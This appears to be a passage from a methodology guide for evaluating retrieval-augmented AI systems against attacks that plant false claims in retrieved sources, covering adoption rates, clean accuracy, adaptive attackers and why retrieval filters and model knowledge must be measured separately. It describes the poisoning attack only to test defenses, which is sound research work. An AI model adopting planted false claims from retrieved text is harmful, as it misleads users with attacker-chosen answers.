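- Adoption is the share of those questions on which the model gives the target answer. The report should say how often the correct answer appears beside it, and how often the system refuses.
- Clean accuracy covers the same questions without an attack, questions that the attacker didn't target, and questions about genuine recent updates. Refusals count as wrong.
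- All of these results should appear separately for facts the model knows and facts it doesn't, which the tester can establish by first asking each question without any evidence.

The tester should also repeat the attack after explaining the defence to the attacker and allowing them several attempts within the same budget. The tester should run each question several times.

Retrieval and adoption need separate figures because two defenses can reduce an attack's success rate equally on one dataset but not on another. If a system retrieves the false claim for 90% of attacked questions and adopts it in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 45% of the time. Either a source filter that halves retrieval or a more knowledgeable model that halves adoption would reduce that rate to 22.5%. On a company's private records, the filter could work just as well, but the model would lose most of its advantage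 because it would know little about their contents.
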